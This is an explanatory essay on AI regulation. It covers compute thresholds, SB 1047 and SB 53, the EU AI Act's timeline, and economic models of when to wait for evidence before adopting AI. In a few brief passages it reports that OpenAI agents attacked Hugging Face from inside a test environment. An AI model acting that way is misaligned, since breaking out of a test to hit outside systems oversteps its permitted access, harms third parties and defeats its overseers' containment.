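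Governments can write some rules without predicting the next AI model. A dangerous virus spreads the same way whether or not a model helped to design it, so they can regulate laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Frontier development is also concentrated in a few companies, as nuclear power is, which should make it easier to regulate. But the article lists artificial intelligence among its hard cases, because the term covers so many activities that a rule for "AI" is likely to include harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. The record of rules catching up with technology is reassuring only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and people can repair it.

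Collingridge thought some control was possible. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite his dilemma but ignore his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct. They also report the criticism that he separates technology too neatly from society, as if people first invented a technology and then reacted to it.

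The division into early and late stages fits frontier AI especially poorly. People have to start learning again with each new model, while the companies, data centres and customers around it are already in place. A government can therefore face both difficulties at once, because nobody understands the new model yet and the industry is already hard to restrain.

### Should a rule cover models or companies?

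LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that any law with special rules for frontier models must define them so that companies can tell whether they have to comply. Before choosing a definition, legislators have to decide whether the law should apply to uses of AI, to models, or to the companies that build them.

A law on how AI is used would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. A law whose duties start when a company puts a model on the market would have missed it too. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern the computing power that models use after training, says that exemptions for internal deployment weaken the EU AI Act for a similar reason.

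*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. A company's security and testing practices affect everything it builds and probably change more slowly than its models.

But a rule for companies also needs a threshold. One based on revenue would leave out a developer with a lot of money but no sales. In April 2025, investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product, at $32 billion. A threshold based on research spending would include such a company, but officials would then have to decide what counts as research.

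A rule for models can also cover a company's internal work if its duties begin early enough. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required safeguards before training started. For an accident like the July attack, when the duties begin may matter more than whether the law regulates the model or its developer.

### Why training compute is a poor measure of danger

Most rules for frontier models use training compute to determine which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 1047 would have set one ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

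Compute has advantages as a measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for the ability to pause AI development, favours it because regulators can count it and act early. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but no one can test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists.

The amount of compute used to train a model can be an unreliable guide to what the model can do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3, which was released five months later, in December 2024. Training Llama took 30.84 million hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs). Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on weaker chips, yet it performed as well or better. Meta reports that its training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which is above the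 EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk. DeepSeek's run was well below the threshold, so the EU would apply that presumption to Llama but not to DeepSeek-V3.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued for three years after EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, a typical frontier model would use 64 times as much compute, and the threshold would cover many models far behind the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023 can now fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude the models far behind the frontier, but it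 would also let more of these capable models escape the rules.

Developers can also get around a threshold, on purpose or not. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, citing earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a trained model, or letting the finished model use more computation when it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the last method well known in 2024. None of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* compares imposes a duty based on computation used after training.

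People can disagree even about how to count the compute used to develop a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a developer could leave out much of its work if the rules ignored abandoned branches of a training run or repeated calculations. It also recommends counting the compute behind a "teacher" model whose outputs help train a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that no government has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report.

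Training compute is still useful for deciding which developers officials should look at first, but it becomes a problem when a law treats every model below a compute threshold as safe.

### What Congress missed about home taping

A law can also target a danger that soon takes another form. In the early 1990s, record companies feared digital tape recorders because people could use them to make perfect copies of music, and perfect copies of those copies. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on digital recorders and blank media.

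Winter and Bullock write that the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The Act did not treat an ordinary computer as a recording device. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable music player that copied its files from a computer. That year, the file-sharing service Napster let strangers copy each other's music over the internet. Congress was right that digital copying would hurt record companies, but it wrote detailed rules for a machine that few people ended up using.

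AI legislators could make the same mistake if they wrote detailed rules for chatbots that answer dangerous questions, and the main threat turned out to be agents that break into other companies' systems. SB 1047 shows that legislators can sometimes avoid this mistake. The bill's list of safety incidents, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), includes a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours.

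That described the July attack fairly well, two years before it happened. OpenAI's lawyers might still have disputed that the attack counted as an incident under the bill, because an incident had to demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks, or something comparably grave. But the bill's general description of how a model might misbehave held up better than its figure for training cost, which looked doubtful within three months of the veto.

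### SB 1047 and the $100 million line

SB 1047 would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The thresholds would have been lower for fine-tuned versions of such models. Developers of covered models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

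In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, while the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted the law to consider whether people used AI in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

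DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates the training compute from the size of the model and its training data.

| | SB 1047 line | EU AI Act line | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | About 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
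| Cost of that compute | Over $100 million | No cost test | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek got its figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The independent formulas give about 2.5 million hours, so DeepSeek's count is at least plausible for a model of this size, though some people doubted that the company had used so few.

The figure covers only the official training of the final model. DeepSeek says the figure leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. It also leaves out salaries and does not show what the company spent to acquire its chips, so a rival with $6 million and no research team could not have built DeepSeek-V3.

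Another developer's figures suggest how much trial and error such a number can leave out. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes testing four settings for one stage of post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Each test ran on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so this one choice took almost 37,000 GPU hours, more than seven times the 5,000 that DeepSeek reported for all of its post-training. The two projects differed in many ways, but a developer that counts only its last successful run will report far fewer GPU hours than one that also counts the attempts before it.

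These omissions matter a lot for the popular claim that China had built a leading model for $6 million, but less for SB 1047. The bill counted the market price of the computing power used to train the model, not the cost of the whole research programme. Even if DeepSeek had left out nine-tenths of the relevant computing, the total would have been about $56 million, and the training would have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

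DeepSeek-V3 therefore supports Newsom's point that cost is a poor guide to capability. It does not show that the bill missed a dangerous model, since a model can match its rivals on ordinary tests without being able to help anyone cause a catastrophe. A supporter of the bill could answer that the most expensive models usually gain new abilities first, so testing them gives some warning about the cheaper ones that follow. The warning is useful only if someone acts on it before the cheaper models arrive.

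The bill partly allowed for change. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation. But the $100 million cost threshold would have stayed in the statute, adjusted each year for consumer prices. Consumer prices usually rise, while the cost of training a model to a given level of ability has been falling. The adjustment would therefore have raised the threshold while models of the same ability were starting to fall below it.

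A committee analysis for the California State Assembly presented the threshold set in law as a reassurance to smaller developers, because only the legislature could change it. An agency that can raise a threshold can also lower it, and a start-up planning several years ahead might prefer a poor rule that doesn't change to a better one that officials could extend to cover it.

### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2026

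The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, would have regulated AI mainly by use. It would have banned a few practices, imposed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most other software alone. It contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use and can be used for all of these purposes.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the draft AI Act. They added a chapter on general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) cites this late addition as proof that legislators cannot predict how AI will develop. The timing was also lucky, because if the EU had passed the law in early 2022, it would have needed a second law to cover the models that now cause the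 most concern.

Under the new chapter, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, on top of the duties for all general-purpose models. The developer may argue that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, so it could in principle add one like DeepSeek-V3. This makes the threshold less rigid than the one in SB 1047, but the Commission has to notice a model below it and justify the designation.

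The Commission can change some parts of the Act by delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Changing the other parts requires a new law.

| The Commission can change | Only a new law can change |
|---|---|
| The compute line for general-purpose models | The definition of an AI system |
| The criteria for designating other models | The main duties of developers |
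| The listed high-risk uses, within existing areas | The list of banned practices |
| The technical documents that developers must keep | The dates when duties begin |

Schrepel compared eight EU digital laws and found that most require officials to collect information but seldom require them to act on it. The AI Act allows but does not require the Commission to propose changes after a technological breakthrough, and no national authority can start the process in its place. Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses and remove those that no longer pose a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall, so Schrepel's claim that it cannot remove them is too strong.

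In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed the compute threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since the Act came into force in 2024, so the legislative procedure does not explain why it has not changed. Officials may have lacked a better number or preferred one that developers already knew.

The EU also had trouble with its deadlines. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. On 27 July, six days before the deadline, a law called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, and job applicants have to wait another 16 months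 for the protections.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect closer to schedule. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The chapter that negotiators added last therefore became enforceable before most of the high-risk rules in the original draft. One likely reason is that it applies to far fewer companies, and those companies could follow a code of practice instead of waiting for technical standards for whole industries. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

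### Why waiting for certainty is risky too

Detailed rules go out of date quickly, but Winter and Bullock argue that a government that writes none until the dangers are clear will start too late, because officials need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and obtain suitable legal powers. Even if the government could pass an emergency law in a week, it could not train people to enforce it in that time. A late response may also be a poor one. LaForge and colleagues argue that policymakers who panic over a new ability may regulate it in a way that locks in some of its worst features.

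The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Its first full edition, in January 2025, explained that AI can advance so quickly that policymakers have to weigh its risks before much scientific evidence exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in AI's abilities and could rule out some protective measures.

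The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's dilemma because serious harm may arrive during the wait, before anyone has had time to depend on the technology. Collingridge thought that control would become slow and expensive as people came to depend on it.

Newsom's veto message shows how hard it is to satisfy both sides. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he insisted that its rules be based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their abilities. Experts he had asked for advice published their report in June 2025. That September, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold but dropped the $100 million training-cost test, and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more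 than $500 million in annual revenue. The extra year gave legislators time to learn from DeepSeek, but it also left California without such duties for frontier developers until January 2026.

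## When does it pay to wait for evidence?

Society can use a new AI system now or wait for evidence about its dangers, a choice much like the one California faced about SB 1047. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, at first for projects that would destroy natural areas, and since 2023 several have modeled the choice for AI. Their advice ranges from very slow adoption to fast release, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

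### Option value and irreversibility

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much the next generation will value it. If people leave the area alone, they can still develop it later, but once they develop it, they can't restore it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the costs of development should include losing the option to preserve the area.

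A step is irreversible if it is impossible or very hard to undo. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached a similar result in the same year, showing that planners take irreversible steps too readily if they treat the average of each uncertain outcome as certain. Both results apply even to someone who doesn't fear risk and cares only about the average outcome. But waiting has option value only if new information will arrive in the meantime and could change the decision.

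Some steps in AI are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. A company that dismisses its translators may not be able to hire them back. Regulation can also be hard to undo, as American restrictions on encryption and on new airlines were. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is therefore an argument against both a permanent ban and a hasty release.

### What a year's delay is worth

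Suppose AI yields 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, and causes a single loss of 500 if it is not. Society can launch it now or wait a year, which gives up one of the ten good years. If the probability of danger is p, launching now yields an average of 100(1 − p) − 500p. If a year of waiting is certain to reveal any danger, society launches only safe AI and averages 90(1 − p). Waiting is better when 500p is more than 10(1 − p), which happens when p is above 10/510, or about 2%.

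The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| What happens during the year | Average loss avoided if AI is dangerous | Cost of waiting if AI is safe | Waiting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are certain to discover any danger | 500 | 10 | 2.0% |
| People discover a danger half the time | 250 | 10 | 3.8% |
| People learn nothing | 0 | 10 | Never |
| People are certain to discover any danger, but a rival launches anyway with 80% probability | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
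| People are certain to discover any danger, but the one-year ban has a 10% chance of never ending | 500 | 19 | 3.7% |

The third row shows why a pause needs a research plan. If nobody learns anything during the pause, society faces the same choice a year later, with one less year of benefits. In that case, it should launch immediately, or not at all if p is above one in six.

In the fourth row, the rival causes the same loss of 500 if its AI is dangerous, so waiting prevents the disaster only one time in five. This considerably raises the threshold at which waiting pays but doesn't remove it. A government that says it can't wait because of China is claiming either that China is almost certain to go ahead or that the danger is quite small.

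The option to wait can also make a project worth pursuing. If p is 20%, launching now loses 20 on average, so a society that had to decide immediately should give up on AI. If it could instead learn the truth by waiting a year, it would expect to gain 72.

### If time alone brings evidence

In the delay example, people learn about AI while nobody uses it. This is learning by waiting, or finding out about a technology's effects as time passes, without using it more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also assume learning by waiting. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster.

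The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster happens at a random date and causes damage in every sector that uses the technology. The economists use "disaster" to mean the discovery that the technology has many harmful uses, which need not be a single event. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others can't. For example, the economists suggest that secondary schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

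In this model, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that AI is dangerous. Suppose people start with a 20% probability of danger, and a real danger would cause a disaster after five years on average. After five years without one, their estimate should fall to about 8%, and after ten years to about 3%. Sectors where AI could do little harm should therefore adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

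A less obvious result is that society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, provided a disaster would do great damage. To see why, suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and would produce 110 with AI. If AI proves harmful, it does damage worth one and a half times its output, and the sector has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. A real danger has a 10% chance of becoming apparent each year, and people discount the future at 5% a year.

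| | AI improves by 2% a year | AI improves by 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old output lost if stuck, in today's value | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Damage beyond AI's own output if stuck, in today's value | 1,833 | 5,500 |
| Adopt once the probability of danger falls below | 5.2% | 2.7% |

A more capable technology does more damage in the wrong hands, so the sector needs to be surer before it commits to it. Fast improvement also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. The effect takes some time to appear, because at first fast improvement also widens AI's lead over the old technology.

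Firms adopt AI too early if they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A government could correct both mistakes with a different tax for each sector. If it can't tax sectors separately, it can still help by banning AI in the most dangerous ones until the risk is low enough.

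The weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis is the assumption that people learn as quickly about a technology nobody uses as about one everyone uses. They defend this as a simplification, since many misuses come to light without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for an AI system's ability to write malicious code, which researchers can test. It is much less reasonable for their own example of schools, because nobody can see how chatbots affect pupils across a generation until many pupils use them.

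The model also covers only the use of AI. In it, the new technology improves at a fixed rate whatever society does, so the model can't be used to decide how to handle dangers that arise during development. It also isn't designed for human extinction. For that case, Acemoglu and Lensman point to work by the economist Charles Jones, in which the right decision depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

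### If people learn only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing, which means finding out about a technology's effects by building or using more of it. In his model, the chance that people discover a real harm in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so there is no chance of discovering it in that period if nobody uses AI.

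Suppose that in each period, full adoption brings a benefit of 10 and harmful AI also does damage of 50. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

| Probability that AI is harmful | If people can abandon AI later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All |
| 15% | All | 73% |
| 20% | All | 50% |
| 22% | All | 44% |
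| 30% | All | None |
| 40% | None | None |

At a 30% probability of harm, full adoption loses 5 on average in the first period. But it shows for certain whether AI is harmful, and the chance to continue with harmless AI is worth 6.3, which more than offsets the loss. If people can't abandon AI, any harm continues into the second period, and full adoption is no longer worthwhile. When the probability of harm is between about 12% and 23%, the best course is to adopt AI in part of the economy first and expand if nothing goes wrong.

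These figures come from the payoffs in the model. The formulas in the 2024 draft put the two upper limits too high, because one has a sign error and the other leaves out the comparison with not adopting. Correcting them narrows the range in which fast adoption is worthwhile, but Gans's main conclusion still holds.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". That description is fair when people can reverse their decision. When they can't, Gans himself finds a reason for caution, although even a fairly pessimistic society should try AI on a limited scale.

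Learning by doing works only if people survive the harm and notice it in time. In the delay example, launching dangerous AI reveals the danger only by causing the whole loss of 500. Harm can also stay hidden during wide use if nobody is measuring the right thing. In a guest article for Business and Finance, Gans mentions Freon. Companies sold this refrigerant for more than 40 years before chemists worked out in 1974 that such gases damage the ozone layer.

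People may learn enough from small trials, without full adoption. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow a system's immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In their model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe each developer's beliefs.

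However, the safety of a trial depends on how well the test environment contains the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and withdrawing the model afterwards could not undo the break-in.

### If the developer knows more than the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone sees the same evidence, and so does Gans. In practice a developer sees its own test results first and may not share them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how soon. The regulator has an initial estimate of the danger and judges each rule by how badly it could turn out.

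The best rule in the model charges the developer an entry fee and sets a hard limit on scale. Below that limit, the developer pays nothing extra for scaling up. For example, suppose both sides think AI is 60% likely to be safe. For each unit of scale, the developer gains 1 if AI is safe and loses 1 if it isn't. Society has the same gains and losses, but if AI is dangerous, it also suffers extra harm equal to 0.02 times the square of the scale.

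| Scale of development | Developer's average gain | Society's average gain, before any fee |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −10 |
| 100 | 20 | −60 |

The developer always wants to go further, while society does worse and worse. Under the model's rule, the developer would pay 5 to take part, and all development would stop at 25. At that point society breaks even on the technology and keeps the fee. If money couldn't make up for the harm, the limit would fall to 12.5.

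The developer pays no further charge below the limit because it should respond only to what it learns. A tax on each step could make it stop for financial reasons even when its tests look good. If it stops without such a tax, it must have seen something worrying, and society, which has more to lose, would also want to stop.

The hard limit protects against false optimism. Some dangers give no warning until they cause a disaster. Each step without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, so the developer continues when society, with the same evidence, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without any rule, this can lead to unlimited losses. A tax that rises in proportion to scale doesn't reliably prevent these losses, because a slightly more optimistic developer will pay it and continue.

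The regulator can move the limit as its own estimate of the danger changes, so it benefits from experts who can interpret new evidence. But someone must first measure how far a developer has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest training compute as one measure for AI, though compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

### A speed limit for developers

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how developers learn both from the passage of time and from building more. Scaling up teaches people something but can't be undone, while waiting keeps the option to stop but delays the benefits. A side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed, and may then change how people interpret earlier results.

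Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the developer may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The developer may go more slowly without paying anything. For example, the regulator might let the scale reach 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, but if bad news arrives after the second year, the cap stays at 4.

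The paper's two theorems say the following in plain words:

- No other rule has a better worst case. Whatever the developer privately learns, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology with its own information.
- Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to replace later. The proof requires a finite number of technology levels.

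The developer can depart from the regulator's path only by going more slowly. It would do so if it had seen bad news or wanted to keep the option of stopping. Society has even more reason to value that option, so it gains on average from the delay. The second theorem matters because developers can exploit a rule they expect the regulator to change, for example by rushing or holding back to influence the next version.

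The guarantee covers only developers who do badly when society does badly. They may care less about the harm, or gain more from success, but they can't profit from a technology that hurts everyone else. This excludes a social media platform that makes money from disinformation. The model also has only one developer, and a company that fears losing its market to a rival may continue after bad news that would have led a monopolist to stop.

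Slow scaling can also give people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit is still the best rule in that case, though the path has to reflect the extra benefit. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and that policy action might not be needed for some time.

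### If safety research has to produce the protection

In most of the models so far, danger is a fact that people discover. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead treats safety as something that developers produce. A developer divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable AI and researching safety, and everything it learns about safety makes its later AI less dangerous. Waiting therefore helps only to the extent that developers use the time for safety research.

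Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling and to delay no new capability by more than 12 months. The limit is 12 months because a rival would need about that long to catch up. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

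Without any safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. To get under the ceiling, the developer has to halve the danger almost six times. If it devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take roughly 17. It has 30 months, the 18 it would need anyway plus the 12 the deadline allows. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

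The developer also has to build the models, so Gan looks for a plan that leaves enough time for this. He proposes that the developer spend 12 months only on safety research and then follow its original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the research originally planned needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety work.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Can the regulator promise both? |
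|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown |
| At least 0.69 | Yes, with a year of safety research first |
| At least 1 | Yes, with only 7.5 months of safety research first |

If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the services they would have received over five years. The whole loss would fall in the first two and a half years, when they would receive nothing. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a shorter plan also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of their services over five years.

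The choice between the two promises determines whether the risk or the timing of new models is uncertain. A rule that fixes how much computing power goes to each use also fixes when new models arrive, so the risk depends on how well safety research works. A strict ceiling fixes the monthly risk, so new models arrive later if safety research works less well than expected. In the scenario, the delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

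Delay can make catastrophe more likely. If safety research achieves nothing, one of the rules Gan tests raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because it leaves each dangerous model in use for longer before the scenario ends. In the basic scenario, an early pause is best because what developers learn protects every later model. But if stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start a pause would be a little over nine months into the scenario.

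The 75% and several other inputs are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. The model assumes that the developer obeys and that outside assessors can measure the danger, and it again has a deadline instead of a rival. A developer that stayed exactly at the monthly ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the low risk in the results comes from the research plan and not from the ceiling alone.

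In a companion paper, Gan considers where the extra computing power for safety should come from. Developers could take it from customers, which would keep new models on schedule, or from capability research, which would delay them. Using the spending shares in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that customers lose less service when it comes from capability research. This favours slowing work on new models over rationing current ones.

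### Why the models disagree

Gans traces his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to a single assumption. They assume that the harm from AI becomes known over time whether or not anyone adopts it, so they recommend patience. Gans assumes that learning about the harm depends on adopting AI, so he often recommends moving faster. How much people should risk to learn then depends on whether they can reverse the steps they take.

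Neither assumption is true of AI in general, because different harms become apparent in different ways. The table below combines the two questions, and its advice simplifies what the models imply.

| | Tests or time can reveal the harm | Only wide use can reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **People can undo the step** | Test, and release fairly soon | Release widely and watch closely |
| **People cannot undo the step** | Wait for the results | Expand in small steps |

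A single model can belong in several of these categories. Experts can test its ability to break into networks before release, but its effect on how pupils learn to write will become clear only in schools. The developer can withdraw the model if it runs on the developer's own computers, but not after publishing the weights. It could therefore make sense to release the model to paying customers after short tests, hold back the weights for much longer, and introduce it in a few school districts before the rest.

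Koh and Sanguanmoo's models also fit this pattern. Their hard limit suits a regulator that learns little while the developer learns a lot, and their speed limit suits one that learns as time passes. Gan's model differs because everyone in it already believes that AI is dangerous and is unsure only how quickly research can reduce the danger. Someone who expects safety research to be very productive could support a short pause for Gan's reasons even if it would reveal nothing about whether today's models are safe.

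The advice in all these papers is based on assumptions about learning, not measurements of it. Governments could collect some of the missing evidence, for example by recording how many of the serious problems that appear after a model's release had already shown up in tests. If the tests had caught nearly all of them, that would favour waiting for test results. If they had caught few, longer testing of the same kind would mostly waste time, and people would learn more from a gradual release.

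### Lobbying and official mistakes

The regulator in these models wants what is best for society and draws the right conclusions from its evidence. None of the models includes lobbying by companies or a regulator that misreads a test. The delay example can show roughly how much these omissions matter.

Suppose again that a year of waiting is certain to reveal any danger, so that waiting is the better choice if p exceeds 2%. If lobbyists persuade officials to ignore half of the warnings, waiting prevents only half of the disasters, and the threshold rises to 3.8%. If officials heed every warning but wrongly condemn safe AI 10% of the time, society sometimes loses all the benefits, and the threshold rises to 3.7%. With both problems, it rises to about 7%. A company that wants to keep rivals out might instead lobby to extend the ban, which would raise the threshold further.

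These failings weaken the case for waiting but don't defeat it, and they affect the alternatives too. Gans favours adopting quickly and correcting later when people can reverse the adoption, but this also needs officials who notice harm and are willing to act against a profitable product. By then the product has customers and the company has more money to spend on lobbying. Automatic limits like those Koh and Sanguanmoo propose leave fewer decisions to officials, but lobbyists can still influence where a limit starts and when it moves.

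Every line in these examples also requires an estimate of p. Someone who accepts 10%, the survey figure that Scher cites, would wait in all the cases above in which people learn something, while someone who puts p below 1% would never wait. Governments get advice from both and have to decide even if neither can persuade the other.

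## How can a government choose when nobody agrees on the odds?

A government that can't settle on one value of p still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have developed several rules for this. Some need a probability for each possible future, while others need only a score for each policy in each future. The rules can lead to different policies from the same scores, so the government also has to choose a rule.

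The table scores three policies in three futures. The numbers are hypothetical, and each score combines everything that people gain or lose.

| Policy | AI progress reaches a plateau | Progress is fast and benign | Progress is fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | 10 | 100 | −200 |
| Prepare, with triggers | 9 | 97 | −40 |
| License now | 6 | 70 | −20 |

Under the hands-off policy, the state only enforces general law. A state that prepares pays for tests and expert staff, and writes strict rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs. A trigger is a condition stated in advance, such as a model passing a certain test of hacking ability. Preparing costs a little in the two good futures and prevents most of the damage in the dangerous one. If the state licenses now, every frontier model needs permission from the start, which prevents even more damage but delays useful products.

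### Expected value

The usual method is to give each future a probability, multiply a policy's score in each future by that future's probability, and add up the results. Suppose officials think a plateau is 20% likely, fast, benign progress 70% likely, and fast, dangerous progress 10% likely. Preparing then has an expected value of 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 × 97 − 0.1 × 40, or 65.7. Hands-off gets 52 and licensing 48.2, so the government should prepare.

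Most economists reason this way, including Acemoglu and Lensman in their model of AI adoption. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had assigned probabilities and maximised the average. A defender can say that officials who refuse to name a probability are still acting on one, and that nobody can criticise it because they haven't stated it.

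Savage's proof concerns one person, though, so it doesn't establish whose probabilities a government should use when its advisers disagree. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions in such cases often undermines trust and leads to worse decisions.

The disagreement may not affect the choice. If the chance of a plateau stays at 20%, preparing has the highest expected value whenever the chance of danger is between about 1.6% and 47%. A hands-off approach is better below that range, and licensing is better above it.

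### The precautionary principle
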